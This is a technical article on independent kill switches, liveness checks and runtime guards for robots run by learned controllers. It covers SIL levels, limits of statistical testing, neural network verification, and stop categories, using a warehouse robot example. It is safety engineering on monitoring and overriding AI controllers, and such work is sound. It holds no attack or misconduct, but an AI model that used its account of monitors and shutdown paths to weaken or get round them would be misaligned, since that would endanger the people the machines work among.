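# Independent Kill Switches and Liveness Verification for Learned Controllers of Physical Systems

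## What an independent shutdown path is

An independent shutdown path is a chain of equipment that can bring a machine or industrial plant to a safe state without relying on the controller that normally runs it. The chain has its own sensors, decision logic and final switch or valve. The *safe state* is the condition engineers choose in advance for when they can no longer trust the controller. For a small robot, this is usually standing still with no torque in the motors. The *kill switch*, the last element of the chain, cuts energy to the motors or takes away the controller's authority over them.

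Chemical plants, nuclear reactors and factory robots had such chains long before neural networks controlled machines. Trained models make the problem harder because a model that has stopped responding to its surroundings can keep issuing commands that look normal. The shutdown path therefore has to use other evidence to determine whether the controller is still responding.

### The control loop

Automatic machines run on a loop. Sensors measure the machine and its surroundings, a controller computes a command from the measurements, and actuators (motors, valves, brakes) carry out the command, which changes what the sensors measure next. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes industrial robots this way in its technical manual, with signals going from the sensors to a computer and commands going from the computer to the arm. The sequence of those commands is the *command stream*.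 A break anywhere in the loop can have the same outward effect. For example, the machine keeps moving without regard to what is in front of it whether the camera or the controller has failed.

In a programmed controller, an engineer has written the rule that turns measurements into commands, for example "if the nearest obstacle is closer than two metres, slow down", and another engineer can read and check it. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes most industrial robots as fairly simple machines that strictly execute their programmed tasks. OSHA notes that a robot's movements are predictable as long as the workpiece and the environment stay the same, but that complex programs contain movements so rare that workers do not expect them.

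A *learned controller* gets its rule from training. An algorithm adjusts a large set of numerical weights until the outputs score well on recorded examples or in simulation. The finished rule is spread across those weights, so no single line corresponds to "slow down for people". Mint, reporting from a robotics trade fair in Chicago, calls traditional robots "deterministic" and AI-driven humanoids "probabilistic". The contrast is useful but a little loose, since a network with fixed weights may well return the same command whenever it receives the same input. But a camera in a busy warehouse hardly ever delivers the same input twice, and nobody can tell from the weights what the network will do with a new one.

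Ordinary controllers were never the main defence against accidents. *Functional safety*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, says that engineers normally design plant control systems for flexible operation and maximum production rather than to prevent accidents, and that failures of these systems often lead to accidents. A policy trained to move boxes quickly is likewise designed for production rather than accident prevention.

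### From sensor to final element

IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industries, defines a safety instrumented system as any combination of sensors, logic solvers and final elements (cited in Honeywell slides, 2017). ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard on emergency stops, divides the equipment in nearly the same way, into input, processing and output elements.

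The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop by a cross-industry group, works through a typical chain that protects a plant against excess pressure. Three transmitters measure the pressure. The logic solver, a small and separate computer, reads all three and starts a shutdown, called a *trip*, when at least two readings are too high. Requiring two high readings reduces *spurious trips*, which are trips with no real fault behind them. In a trip, the logic solver switches its outputs, solenoid valves release the actuators, and two shut-off valves close, either of which is enough on its own.

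The workshop also gives the average probability that each part fails when the plant needs it: 0.000236 for the transmitters, 0.0000019 for the logic solver and 0.00105 for the valves. The total is 0.00129, or about one failure in 777 demands. The valves account for roughly four fifths of this and the logic solver for less than a fifth of one per cent. A robot designer who refines the monitor (the decision-making part of the path) and neglects the brake may be improving the part less likely to fail.

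But the calculation covers only random hardware failures and assumes that a yearly test reveals every hidden fault. It leaves out mistakes in the specification or software, which matter more when the monitor has to assess a learned controller than when it compares a pressure with a limit.

All of these parts need some separation from the controller. Guidance from the 61508 Association (2023) lists field sensors, final control elements, logic solver and wiring as points to consider. Older HSE guidance for major-hazard plants adds any power or compressed air that the safety function needs. Texas Instruments (2022), a chip maker, describes a traditional robot layout with two safety controllers outside the application processor, each with its own data, clock and power paths.

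### Four things that people call a stop

ISO defines an *emergency stop*, the red button on a machine, as a function that a single human action initiates. It must be available at all times, override every other function of the machine and stay in force until someone deliberately resets it. ISO also classes it as a complementary measure, which means a manufacturer may not use it as a substitute for guards and other safety functions.

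A *protective stop* needs no person. A light curtain, laser scanner or safety computer detects that somebody has come too close, and the robot halts. OPC Foundation, which publishes data standards for industry, cites the 2011 edition of the industrial robot standard as requiring at least one protective stop to which outside protective devices can connect. The current edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), has separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops. The difference can extend to what happens to the motors. On the arms of Universal Robots, a manufacturer, the emergency button brings the arm to a controlled stop and then removes drive power, while the stop triggered by a scanner holds the arm still with the power on. (Engineers sort such differences into stop categories, which matter for the choice of safe state.)

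A *watchdog* is a timer. The controller sends it a periodic signal, the *heartbeat*, and if the next heartbeat does not arrive in time, the watchdog resets the controller or trips the machine. A simple watchdog checks only whether the heartbeat arrives in time.

A *remote order to switch off a model* is a network message that instructs a computer to end the model's program. People also call this a kill switch, but it lacks most of what a shutdown path needs. It works only if the network, the operating system and the receiving software all work. It also ends the computation without removing energy from the machine, so if the motor drives hold their last speed setting, the wheels keep turning after the program stops.

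### The example robot

All later calculations use the same example, a wheeled warehouse robot with one arm. It drives at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. Its learned policy issues a new command every 50 milliseconds, and the robot travels 7.5 centimetres between commands. A separate safety controller can brake the wheels and remove torque from the motors.

The machine is invented but close to real ones. Mint describes wheeled robots with arms from two companies. Cobot's robots move at walking speed and can push hospital carts or sort factory parts. Dexmate's have long arms that reach items on warehouse racks, and the company puts the battery and electronics in the base so the robot does not topple. That makes a wheeled robot an easy case for a shutdown path, whereas a two-legged robot can fall on somebody when it loses power.

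### Three ways a controller fails

The controller can stop sending commands because its program crashes or a cable comes loose. If the motor drives are set to stop when commands stop, the robot halts and a bystander has ample time to react, but if they hold the last command, the robot keeps driving at full speed until something intervenes. A watchdog suits this failure well. One that trips after three missed commands would react within 150 milliseconds, or 22.5 centimetres of travel.

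The controller can also freeze while still sending commands. A camera driver may keep delivering the same image, or one program may keep transmitting the last output of another that has hung. Commands still arrive 20 times a second in the right format, so a watchdog that only checks for their arrival never times out. In an empty aisle even the movement is correct, because a healthy controller would also send "straight ahead at 1.5 metres per second".

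The controller can also run but issue the wrong commands. The sensors work and the policy responds to them, but it steers towards a person in unfamiliar clothing or swings the arm into a shelf. Onlookers may not be able to tell which failure they are watching. Mint mentions a humanoid that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China, but does not give the cause of either.

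If an attentive worker presses the stop button one second after the first visible sign of trouble, the robot has already travelled 1.5 metres and still has to stop. The one-second figure is an assumption, and an optimistic one for someone who also has other work to do. DGUV, the German statutory accident insurance body, divides a robot's stopping time into a reaction time, which the electronics and relays take up, and a braking time, both of which add to the worker's one second.

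When a controller freezes, the first visible sign is that the robot does not slow down when it should. Suppose the robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second and a worker takes one second to notice and press the stop button. If the robot normally starts to slow three metres from a person, the electronics and brakes must stop it within the 1.5 metres left after the button press. If it normally starts to slow at 1.5 metres, the worker presses the button at the moment of contact. A sudden wrong command close to a person leaves even less time.

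For comparison, OSHA describes a manual mode for workers who programme a robot from inside its space. In this mode the robot must move slowly enough for a person to avoid hazardous contact, and never faster than 250 millimetres per second. The example robot moves at six times that limit. The button is still useful when the trouble is slow and visible, such as when a robot creeps out of its lane or an arm gradually lets a load sag. It also works on a silent controller if the aisle ahead is long and clear.

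All this assumes that somebody is watching and knows what to do. In its guidance, HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten, and one time in a hundred at best. Posch recounts two deaths in which nobody was watching or nobody knew what to do. In 1979 a transfer vehicle at a Ford plant in Michigan crushed Robert Williams, and half an hour passed before anyone found him. In 1981 a robot arm in Japan killed Kenji Urada in front of colleagues who did not know that opening the safety fence would cut the power. Both machines were conventional, but a learned controller would not help bystanders respond any faster.

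### Two meanings of liveness

The word *liveness* has one meaning in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, and another in everyday engineering.

In formal methods, a liveness property states that something good eventually happens, such as a robot delivering a box, while a safety property states that something bad never happens. MPI-SWS's research project *Liveness Shielding of AI Systems* uses "liveness" in this formal sense. It develops mechanisms that guide a learned policy as it runs, so that the policy avoids unsafe behaviour and eventually reaches its goals. Liveness in this sense is difficult to use in a shutdown path because no finite period of watching can prove a violation. A robot that has not delivered the box after an hour may still deliver it in the next one, so a monitor can act only on a deadline.

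Engineers usually call a component live if it still responds, and they test this with a heartbeat. From here on, we use a stricter definition, in which a controller or sensor is live if it is still responding to the *present* state of the world. A frozen controller that keeps running can pass every heartbeat test without being live in this sense. A controller that responds promptly but steers into a shelf is live, so detecting that failure requires a different kind of check, such as a limit on speed or distance.

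### Safety integrity levels

Engineers use the *safety integrity level*, or SIL, a scale from the international standard IEC 61508, to grade how often a safety function may fail, with higher levels being stricter. They rate a function that sits idle for years until it is needed by how often it fails when called upon, and one that acts all the time by its dangerous failures per hour. HSE sets the boundary between the two kinds of function at one demand a year. The 61508 Association gives the per-demand ranges, and PR electronics, an instrument maker, lists the ranges for both measures.

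| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

Each range includes its lower figure but not its upper one. The pressure protection described above, at 0.00129 per demand, is in the SIL 2 range and slightly too high for SIL 3. A level describes a complete safety function. HSE warns that the designer must still check the whole chain even if a bought-in component has a quoted SIL.

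A warehouse robot that works among people may need its protective stop many times a day, so the hourly measure applies to it. Doosan Robotics' manual page *Safety-rated Stop Function* gives an example of what current hardware achieves. The emergency stop has 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, about one in 4,000 years of continuous operation, and reaches SIL 3. The protective stop has 3.92 × 10⁻⁷, about one in 290 years, and reaches SIL 2.

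The button has the better figure, but that figure covers only the equipment, not the person who has to press it. HSE counts the operator as part of the safety system wherever the function depends on one. An operator who fails one time in ten keeps the function below SIL 1, and one who fails one time in a hundred limits it to SIL 1, however good the electronics are.

The same scale shows how much an engineer would have to prove before omitting a separate path. HSE does not allow anyone to claim a rate below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, about one in 11 years, for a control system that was not built as a safety system. Even at that rate, the example robot's policy, which issues 72,000 commands an hour, could fail dangerously only once in 7.2 billion commands. To bring the policy into the SIL 2 range, its developers would have to show fewer than one dangerous failure in 72 billion commands.

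## What testing and proof can show about a learned controller

Developers who wanted to rely on the warehouse robot's policy alone would have to show that dangerous failures occur less than once in tens of billions of commands. They could run it for a very long time without a dangerous failure, or they could prove mathematically that it cannot fail in certain ways. Either method can support a modest claim about a small network. For a policy that steers by camera among people, neither can yet demonstrate a failure rate close to the required one, so the safety claim usually has to rest on something outside the policy.

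### What failure-free hours prove

Suppose the policy issues K commands an hour and has the same small probability p of a dangerous failure at every command. The probability of running for T hours without a dangerous failure is then (1 − p)^(KT), which is very nearly e^(−λT), where λ = Kp is the number of dangerous failures per hour. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a NASA paper, uses this approximation.

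A bad policy can get through a trial by luck, so a clean trial gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. The usual choice is the rate at which a clean trial would happen one time in twenty:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

After T hours without a dangerous failure, the developers can claim with 95% confidence that the rate of such failures is below 3/T per hour. To claim a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3, they need 30 million hours without a dangerous failure.

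| Rate to show (per hour) | Clean hours needed | One machine | 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 340 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 340,000 years | 340 years |

These figures assume that every machine runs day and night without a dangerous failure. If one occurs during the trial, the limit rises from 3/T to about 4.7/T, and supporting the same claim of 10⁻⁷ takes 47 million hours. IEC 61508 still recommends statistical testing of software, although *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that another part of the standard recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way.

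Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how reliable a program is likely to be after a failure-free trial. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a program that has run T hours without failure has a probability of T/(T + t) of running another t hours without one, so it has a 50% chance of lasting another T hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots that had passed the 3.4-year trial would log another 10 million hours in a little over a year, with a 25% chance of at least one dangerous failure.

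Fixing faults as testing reveals them does not shorten the testing time much. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which programmers removed six bugs from a program, reducing its failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. They extended the trend to a flight-control target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. They estimated that the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach it, and that the last bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years of running to appear.

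A simulator can supply hours much faster. A thousand simulated robots running at 100 times real speed would log 30 million hours in twelve and a half days. But the resulting limit applies only to the simulated warehouse. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to carry a figure over from one environment to another. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says that a statistical test for even a modest target of one failure in a thousand demands needs a random sample of real use, a test rig that reproduces the real surroundings, and a correct way of telling success from failure. A simulator leaves out whatever its programmers did not think of, such as a worker carrying a mirror, and a trained policy may well fail in exactly those situations.

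A trial's results also apply only to the model tested. Littlewood and Strigini call the possible loss of reliability from a bad fix "unbounded", and they see no remedy except running the repaired program for a long time. With ordinary software, an engineer can at least read the changed lines and argue that the rest behaves as before, but retraining can change every weight in a network. If a company updates the policy on its 1,000 robots once a month, each version runs for a total of about 730,000 hours before the next replaces it. That is enough to support a claim of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, in the SIL 1 range.

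The record of earlier versions is still some evidence about the training process. Littlewood and Strigini also show that after n successes in n attempts, again with no prior opinion, the expected probability that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good versions in a row, the probability that the next will meet its target is 11/12, which gives little assurance when the target is one failure in ten million hours.

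Regulators do certify airliners, which need a catastrophic failure rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that this is possible because engineers examine the design before anyone counts failure-free hours. If the engineers are 95% confident that the design contains no faults, conservative Bayesian inference shows that n failure-free hours make another 10n likely. The manufacturer tests long enough to justify the first year of flying, then uses that year's record to justify the next.

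This argument depends mostly on its first step, which engineers can get wrong even with conventional systems. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, remarks that the expensive analyses behind claims of extremely improbable accidents "are so often wrong". Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible at present to understand a neural network's design well enough for this step. Without that understanding, developers can claim only the 3/T bound.

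### How a verifier checks a network

Neural network verification replaces a sample of tests with a proof about every input in a chosen set. The engineer states a property, which consists of the set of inputs and a rule that the output must obey for all of them. A program called a verifier then looks for a *counterexample*, an input from the set whose output breaks the rule. The verifier proves that there is none, finds one, or runs out of time.

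A toy network shows how the proof works. Its one input, x, is the robot's sideways position in its lane, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. One neuron computes max(0, x) and another computes max(0, −x). This operation, called a ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. The output is the sum of the two neurons' values and sets how hard the robot steers. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1.5.

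1. The verifier passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. With x anywhere between −1 and 1, each neuron gives a value between 0 and 1.
2. Adding the two ranges gives an output between 0 and 2. This is above the limit, so the proof fails, although the true output never exceeds 1. The sum allows for both neurons reaching 1 together, which cannot happen.
3. The verifier splits the inputs at zero and tries each half. For positive x the second neuron stays at 0 and the output is at most 1. The negative half gives the same result, which completes the proof.

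Current verifiers use much tighter bounds than these simple ranges and compute them on graphics processors, but most still alternate between bounding and splitting. Splitting makes large networks hard to verify because each ReLU neuron that might be either on or off doubles the number of possible cases, so thirty such neurons allow about a billion.

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers trained 45 small networks with about 13,000 weights each. Each network takes in five numbers about two aircraft, such as their speeds and the distance between them, and advises whether to turn. One property to be proved is that the network never reports that the way is clear when the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Researchers first proved properties of this kind in 2017, and the networks are still a standard exercise.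 *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 186 problems on them.

The same competition gives a good idea of what researchers now attempt:

| Network | Weights | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a small drone | 275 | 6 | The drone settles into a stable state |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The avoidance advice is right for a type of encounter |
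| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny pixel changes leave the label unchanged |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | The output stays near that of a simpler model |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | Changes to one or more pixels leave the label unchanged |

The entrants faced these problems, and a verifier may run out of time on any of them. The properties to be verified for the networks near the top of the table concern how a machine behaves, while the property for the 138-million-weight classifier concerns small changes to particular photographs.

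Neural network verification is gaining teams and test problems faster than it is moving to larger networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. A year later there were eleven teams and 30 sets, but the largest network was a classifier from a 2022 problem set. OpenVLA, an openly available robot policy from 2024 that works from camera images and written instructions, has about 7 billion weights, some 50 times as many as that classifier and half a million times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Smaller robot policies, such as a network that turns a walking robot's joint angles into motor commands, may have a few hundred thousand weights, which is within the range that verifiers attempt.

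Even with faster verifiers, researchers would still need a property to prove. The warehouse robot should obviously slow down whenever a person is ahead, but no formula picks out the images that contain a person. Researchers therefore often prove *robustness*, which means that the network's answer stays the same when every pixel of a given photograph is allowed to vary slightly. Bloomfield and Rushby object that safety depends on accurate perception, which robustness does not provide. A network that consistently mistakes a crouching worker for a box would pass the robustness test. They add that robustness proofs have not yet scaled to anything like a self-driving car's object detector.

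The taxiing controller in the table, which steers an aircraft by camera, shows one way around the problem. Its developers placed a second network in front of it that generates camera images from the aircraft's position and heading. The verifier then handles four numbers instead of thousands of pixels: the position, the heading error and two values representing changes in the surroundings. This lets the property describe where the aircraft is, which is what engineers care about. But the proof covers only images the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others, for example on a wet evening.

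### From one command to a whole journey

A robot can obey a sound rule at each command and still hit a shelf, because each movement changes the conditions for the next command. *Closed-loop reachability* analyses the controller and the machine together. The engineer begins with a set of starting states, such as all distances between 4.9 and 5.1 metres from a shelf. The tool calculates every command the network might issue from those states, then uses the equations of motion to find every position the robot might reach 50 milliseconds later. If the robot approaches the shelf at 1.4 to 1.5 metres per second, it will then be between 4.825 and 5.03 metres away. The tool checks that no position in this new range is forbidden, and repeats the calculation from there.

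The ranges tend to grow. In this example the range has widened from 20 to 20.5 centimetres, and if each step adds another 0.5 centimetres, it will be 40 centimetres wide after two seconds. On a longer journey the range may grow to include a collision that the real robot would never have, and the proof then fails. Splitting the starting range helps but takes more computation. Ladner and colleagues describe CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich that handles such problems. Their example is a car that has to keep its distance over a certain period, and the proof doesn't cover what happens afterwards.

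A *Lyapunov function* can remove the time limit for some controllers. It gives every state of the machine a number that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If every possible movement from a state inside the bowl lowers the number, the machine cannot leave the bowl and must settle at the target. For a robot that keeps to the middle of a lane, the number might combine its distance from the centre line with its heading error.

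Such functions are hard to find by hand. The University of Waterloo's *Who watches the AI watchman?* describes how the mathematician Jun Liu and his team train a neural network to act as the Lyapunov function, then use a separate, logic-based program to check that it meets the conditions. This division of labour is sensible because a badly trained function fails the check, so nobody has to trust the training. According to the university, the method matched or beat traditional approaches on several control problems.

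The smallest controller in the competition has 275 weights and flies a drone that moves in only two dimensions. Its developers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network that approximates them, so that the verifier would only have to process ReLUs. The certificate therefore applies to an approximation of a simplified drone. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out decades earlier that a proof concerns a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that the real product may differ. Similarly, a proof that the warehouse robot always returns to its lane does not protect a worker who steps into the lane, unless the state includes the worker's position.

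Rounding is a smaller worry. Many verifiers treat numbers as exact, but the robot's computer rounds them. Rounding can change a result that is very close to the limit, so Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's rules. Verifiers also have bugs, and the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards only 10 for a right one.

### Why the same situation can produce different commands

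Tests and proofs are useful only if the policy on the robot behaves like the policy the engineers examined. When it does not, people often call the controller "non-deterministic", but that word covers several problems with different remedies.

Some models are random by design. They calculate a probability for each of several possible outputs and then draw one. Developers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable output, or make the draw repeatable by fixing the *seed*, the number from which the computer generates its random choices.

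Rounding can still make the results differ. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured the effect by sending a large language model the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with random drawing switched off. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words), but at the next token, 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

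The researchers traced the differences to batching, in which a server handles several users' requests together. The number of requests in the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. When they rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the best version of this fix took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

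The experiment was on a chatbot, so the figure of 80 is weak evidence about robots. A robot that runs its policy on its own computer, one image at a time, doesn't share batches with other users, but a fleet that sends its images to a shared server might well see the effect. A rounding difference would usually change a wheel speed by too little to measure, but it could change which side of a pillar the robot passes if the policy scores left and right almost equally.

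Unlike a chatbot's reply, a robot's command can become wrong if it arrives late. If the computer is busy and a command comes out 50 milliseconds late, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second has travelled another 7.5 centimetres. The network has done the same calculation, but the command fits the robot's position when the camera took the picture. Fixing the random seed does not prevent this, so engineers have to limit the delay and check that it stays within the limit.

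Updating the weights is the most drastic change, because it makes a new controller. Thinking Machines notes that new hardware or a new software library version can also change the results slightly, even if the weights stay the same. A company that ships a different combination of weights, hardware and software from the one it tested has therefore not tested the system it ships.

An engineer can remove all of these effects and still be unable to say what the policy will do. A cryptographic *hash function*, for example, always turns the same text into the same string of digits, but changing one letter changes the whole string in a way that nobody can predict without running the calculation. A neural network is usually much smoother than that, but not everywhere. Bloomfield and Rushby cite image classifiers that change their answer completely after alterations too small for a person to see,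 and small stickers that make a classifier misread a traffic sign. These classifiers can be deterministic. A fixed seed guarantees the same mistake for the same image, which helps investigators replay an accident but does not reveal which images lead to mistakes.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's argument for a guard

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers should trust a trained network as little as possible, because they can neither test it for long enough nor understand its design well enough. Engineers should instead add a *guard*, a simpler component that checks the network's behaviour while the machine runs and steps in when a check fails.

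The guard helps because it needs to check only the machine's current situation, while a proof about the policy has to cover every situation that could arise. If engineers build the guard by conventional methods, they can examine and certify it the same way, and the safety of the whole machine then depends only weakly on the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar approach for robots and vehicles that use very large models, with a monitor that can hand over control to a verified backup (the Simplex architecture).

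Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can determine the aircraft's position, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. They call the whole system *assuredly guarded* because neither the check nor the response needs machine learning.

The argument is weaker when the guard has to perceive its surroundings. A guard for a self-driving car can use well-understood physics to check whether a planned manoeuvre would hit anything, but it needs a list of the objects on the road, and that list normally comes from another trained network. If the list is wrong, the check is unreliable. Bloomfield and Rushby call these systems *unassuredly guarded* and concede that no one yet knows how to strongly assure the perception.

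They illustrate the danger with the Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and unknown, and it never worked out where she was heading. A guard that relied on the same software would have had no path to check against.

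A simpler guard could brake for any solid object in front of the car. Bloomfield and Rushby think this helps but does not solve the problem. One official study they cite sorts accidents into 37 categories, and forward collisions are only some of them. A guard that brakes abruptly at every doubtful echo also creates a problem, because the main controller has to drive more cautiously to avoid triggering it.

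They also consider a second trained perception system, different from the first. If each fails once in 10,000 demands, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million. But there is no practical way to show that they are independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain why they probably are not: some situations are simply harder than others, so a case that defeats one system is more likely to defeat the other. (Whether a guard may itself be a trained model is a question with its own literature.)

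The objection is weaker in a warehouse than on a public road. A laser scanner measures distance directly, so a rule such as "brake if anything is within two metres" can be applied without identifying the object as a person or a pallet. The robot will sometimes lose time stopping for pallets, but it can stand still in an aisle without much danger. The operator can also mark out areas where people do not go, much as Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track. The arm is harder to guard because it has to come close to objects when it reaches into a bin, and distance alone does not distinguish a hand from a parcel.

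### The case for proof

Some researchers expect engineers to rely more on proof as verifiers improve. A decade ago, verifiers had trouble with networks of 13,000 weights, and some now attempt problems on networks with many millions. The 2026 competition introduced a richer language for stating properties, including ones that compare two networks or two runs of the same network. An engineer could use it to ask whether an updated controller's output ever differs from the old one's by more than a set amount, which would help keep some of the test hours that an update now invalidates.

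Verifiers are also becoming quicker to build. A team at Stony Brook University took two months to build the program that came second in 2026, using an AI coding assistant to write it. That is a respectable result given the penalty for wrong answers, though a regulator would presumably want to know more about a verifier than its score.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but at present this can make them less accurate. For the vision transformers in the competition, developers cut the number of layers and used special training. The two networks label about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, on a dataset where good classifiers exceed 90%. Other teams accept a weaker guarantee. One tool from Vanderbilt University can handle larger networks by giving a result that holds with a certain probability, but this again raises the question of whether the sampled inputs resemble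 real ones.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI", which would rely mainly on proof, are speculative. Zheng and colleagues see "severe scalability and specification challenges" in verifying very large models directly. They want designers to split the system so that a large model interprets the scene and smaller components with clear rules make the decisions. Proofs about the smaller components look achievable and are worth having, but the interpretation of the scene would still need other evidence.

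Even a complete proof of the policy would not protect the warehouse robot from a frozen camera. The proof shows only that the network returns an acceptable command for every image. If the camera keeps sending an old picture of an empty aisle, the proof still holds, but the robot can hit someone who has since stepped into the aisle.

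## Choosing the safe state and the time allowed to reach it

When a shutdown path detects a frozen camera, it has to put the machine into a safe state. Engineers have to choose that state first, because it determines which parts must keep working after the learned controller has lost its authority, and how quickly they must act. For the warehouse robot, the obvious choice is to brake and stand still. An aircraft in flight cannot do that, and a car that stops on a busy road may cause an accident.

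### Three ways to stop a motor

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the motor's power. IEC 61800-5-2 defines matching functions for the drive, the electronic unit that feeds current to the motor. *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2*, a page by the safety equipment maker Pilz, pairs category 0 with *safe torque off* (STO), category 1 with *safe stop 1* (SS1) and category 2 with *safe stop 2* (SS2).

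In a category 0 stop, the drive cuts the motor's power at once, so the motor cannot produce torque to brake. Schneider Electric's *Application Examples STO* explains that a moving axis then slows only under gravity, friction and similar forces, and may need an external brake. If friction alone slows the warehouse robot by 0.2 metres per second every second, the robot rolls 5.6 metres from full speed. A mechanical brake that slows it ten times as quickly stops it in 0.56 metres. Pilz considers the uncontrolled run-down undesirable in practice and says that engineers generally use STO to prevent a restart, or as the last step of SS1.

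In a category 1 stop, the drive brakes the motor under power and then removes the power. *Safe motion standard EN 61800-5-2* gives presses and loads with high inertia as typical uses. A category 2 stop brakes the same way, but the power stays on and the motor holds its position. The drive's safety function keeps checking that the motor is still.

| Category | Drive function | Effect on a moving arm | Effect on an arm holding up a load |
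|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | STO | It coasts until friction or a brake stops it | The load drops unless a brake holds it |
| 1 | SS1 | It slows under power, then loses power | The motor carries the load during braking, then the brake must |
| 2 | SS2 | It slows under power and stays powered | The motor carries the load as long as the power and the drive work |

The brakes on robot joints usually have springs that close them when the power is cut, but closing takes time. A joint that falls freely for a tenth of a second drops about 5 centimetres, and in two tenths it drops about 20. Friction in the gears reduces this, but a hand under the load may be less than 5 centimetres away. Brakes also wear out, so for vertical axes that people seldom stand under, DGUV recommends an automatic test that loads the brake during normal production, for example whenever the process pauses anyway.

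In category 1 and 2 stops of a machine with a learned controller, the drive must brake by itself when the safety controller signals it. If the policy had to calculate the slowdown, the stop would depend on the component that engineers no longer trust. The drive must also be monitored in case it does not brake. The simplest version of SS1 waits for a fixed time and then removes the torque. If the wait is 0.75 seconds and the drive fails to brake, the warehouse robot covers another 1.1 metres at full speed before its mechanical brake begins to close. A version that monitors the slowdown can cut the power as soon as the speed fails to drop.

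The ISO standard for emergency stops allows only categories 0 and 1, because someone who presses the button may be about to reach into the machine. Category 2 suits frequent interruptions, such as people crossing the robot's aisle, since the robot can resume as soon as they have passed. DGUV calls disconnecting the energy the simplest protection, but says it is often impossible when workers have to clear a fault, set up a machine or run a test.

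One machine may need different stops for different parts. The warehouse robot's wheels can use category 1 with a mechanical brake. Its arm might be halfway through pulling a box off a shelf, and stopping there could leave the box balanced on the edge. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that stopping a physical action midway can create new risks, and recommends that companies approve an exit for each action in advance. For the box, the exit could be a category 2 stop in which the arm holds still until a worker takes the load. But if the arm has pinned somebody against the shelf, holding still and closing the brakes are both wrong, and rescuers need a way to release the joints by hand.

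### When cutting the power causes the accident

Engineers call a design *fail-safe* if a fault leaves the machine in a safe state without anything else having to work. The shut-off valves in the pressure protection described earlier are fail-safe if springs close them when the air supply or electricity fails. A *fail-operational* design keeps enough equipment working after a fault for the machine to reach a safe state under control. This costs more because the machine needs spare sensors, computers, actuators and power to get there.

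Aircraft have few safe states to choose from. A four-rotor drone that loses all power 30 metres up hits the ground two and a half seconds later at 24 metres per second (nearly 90 kilometres an hour). A kill switch that cuts the motors makes sense over an empty field, where a crash is better than letting the drone fly off towards a town. Over a crowd, the safe state is a landing somewhere else, so some part of the aircraft must still be able to fly it there.

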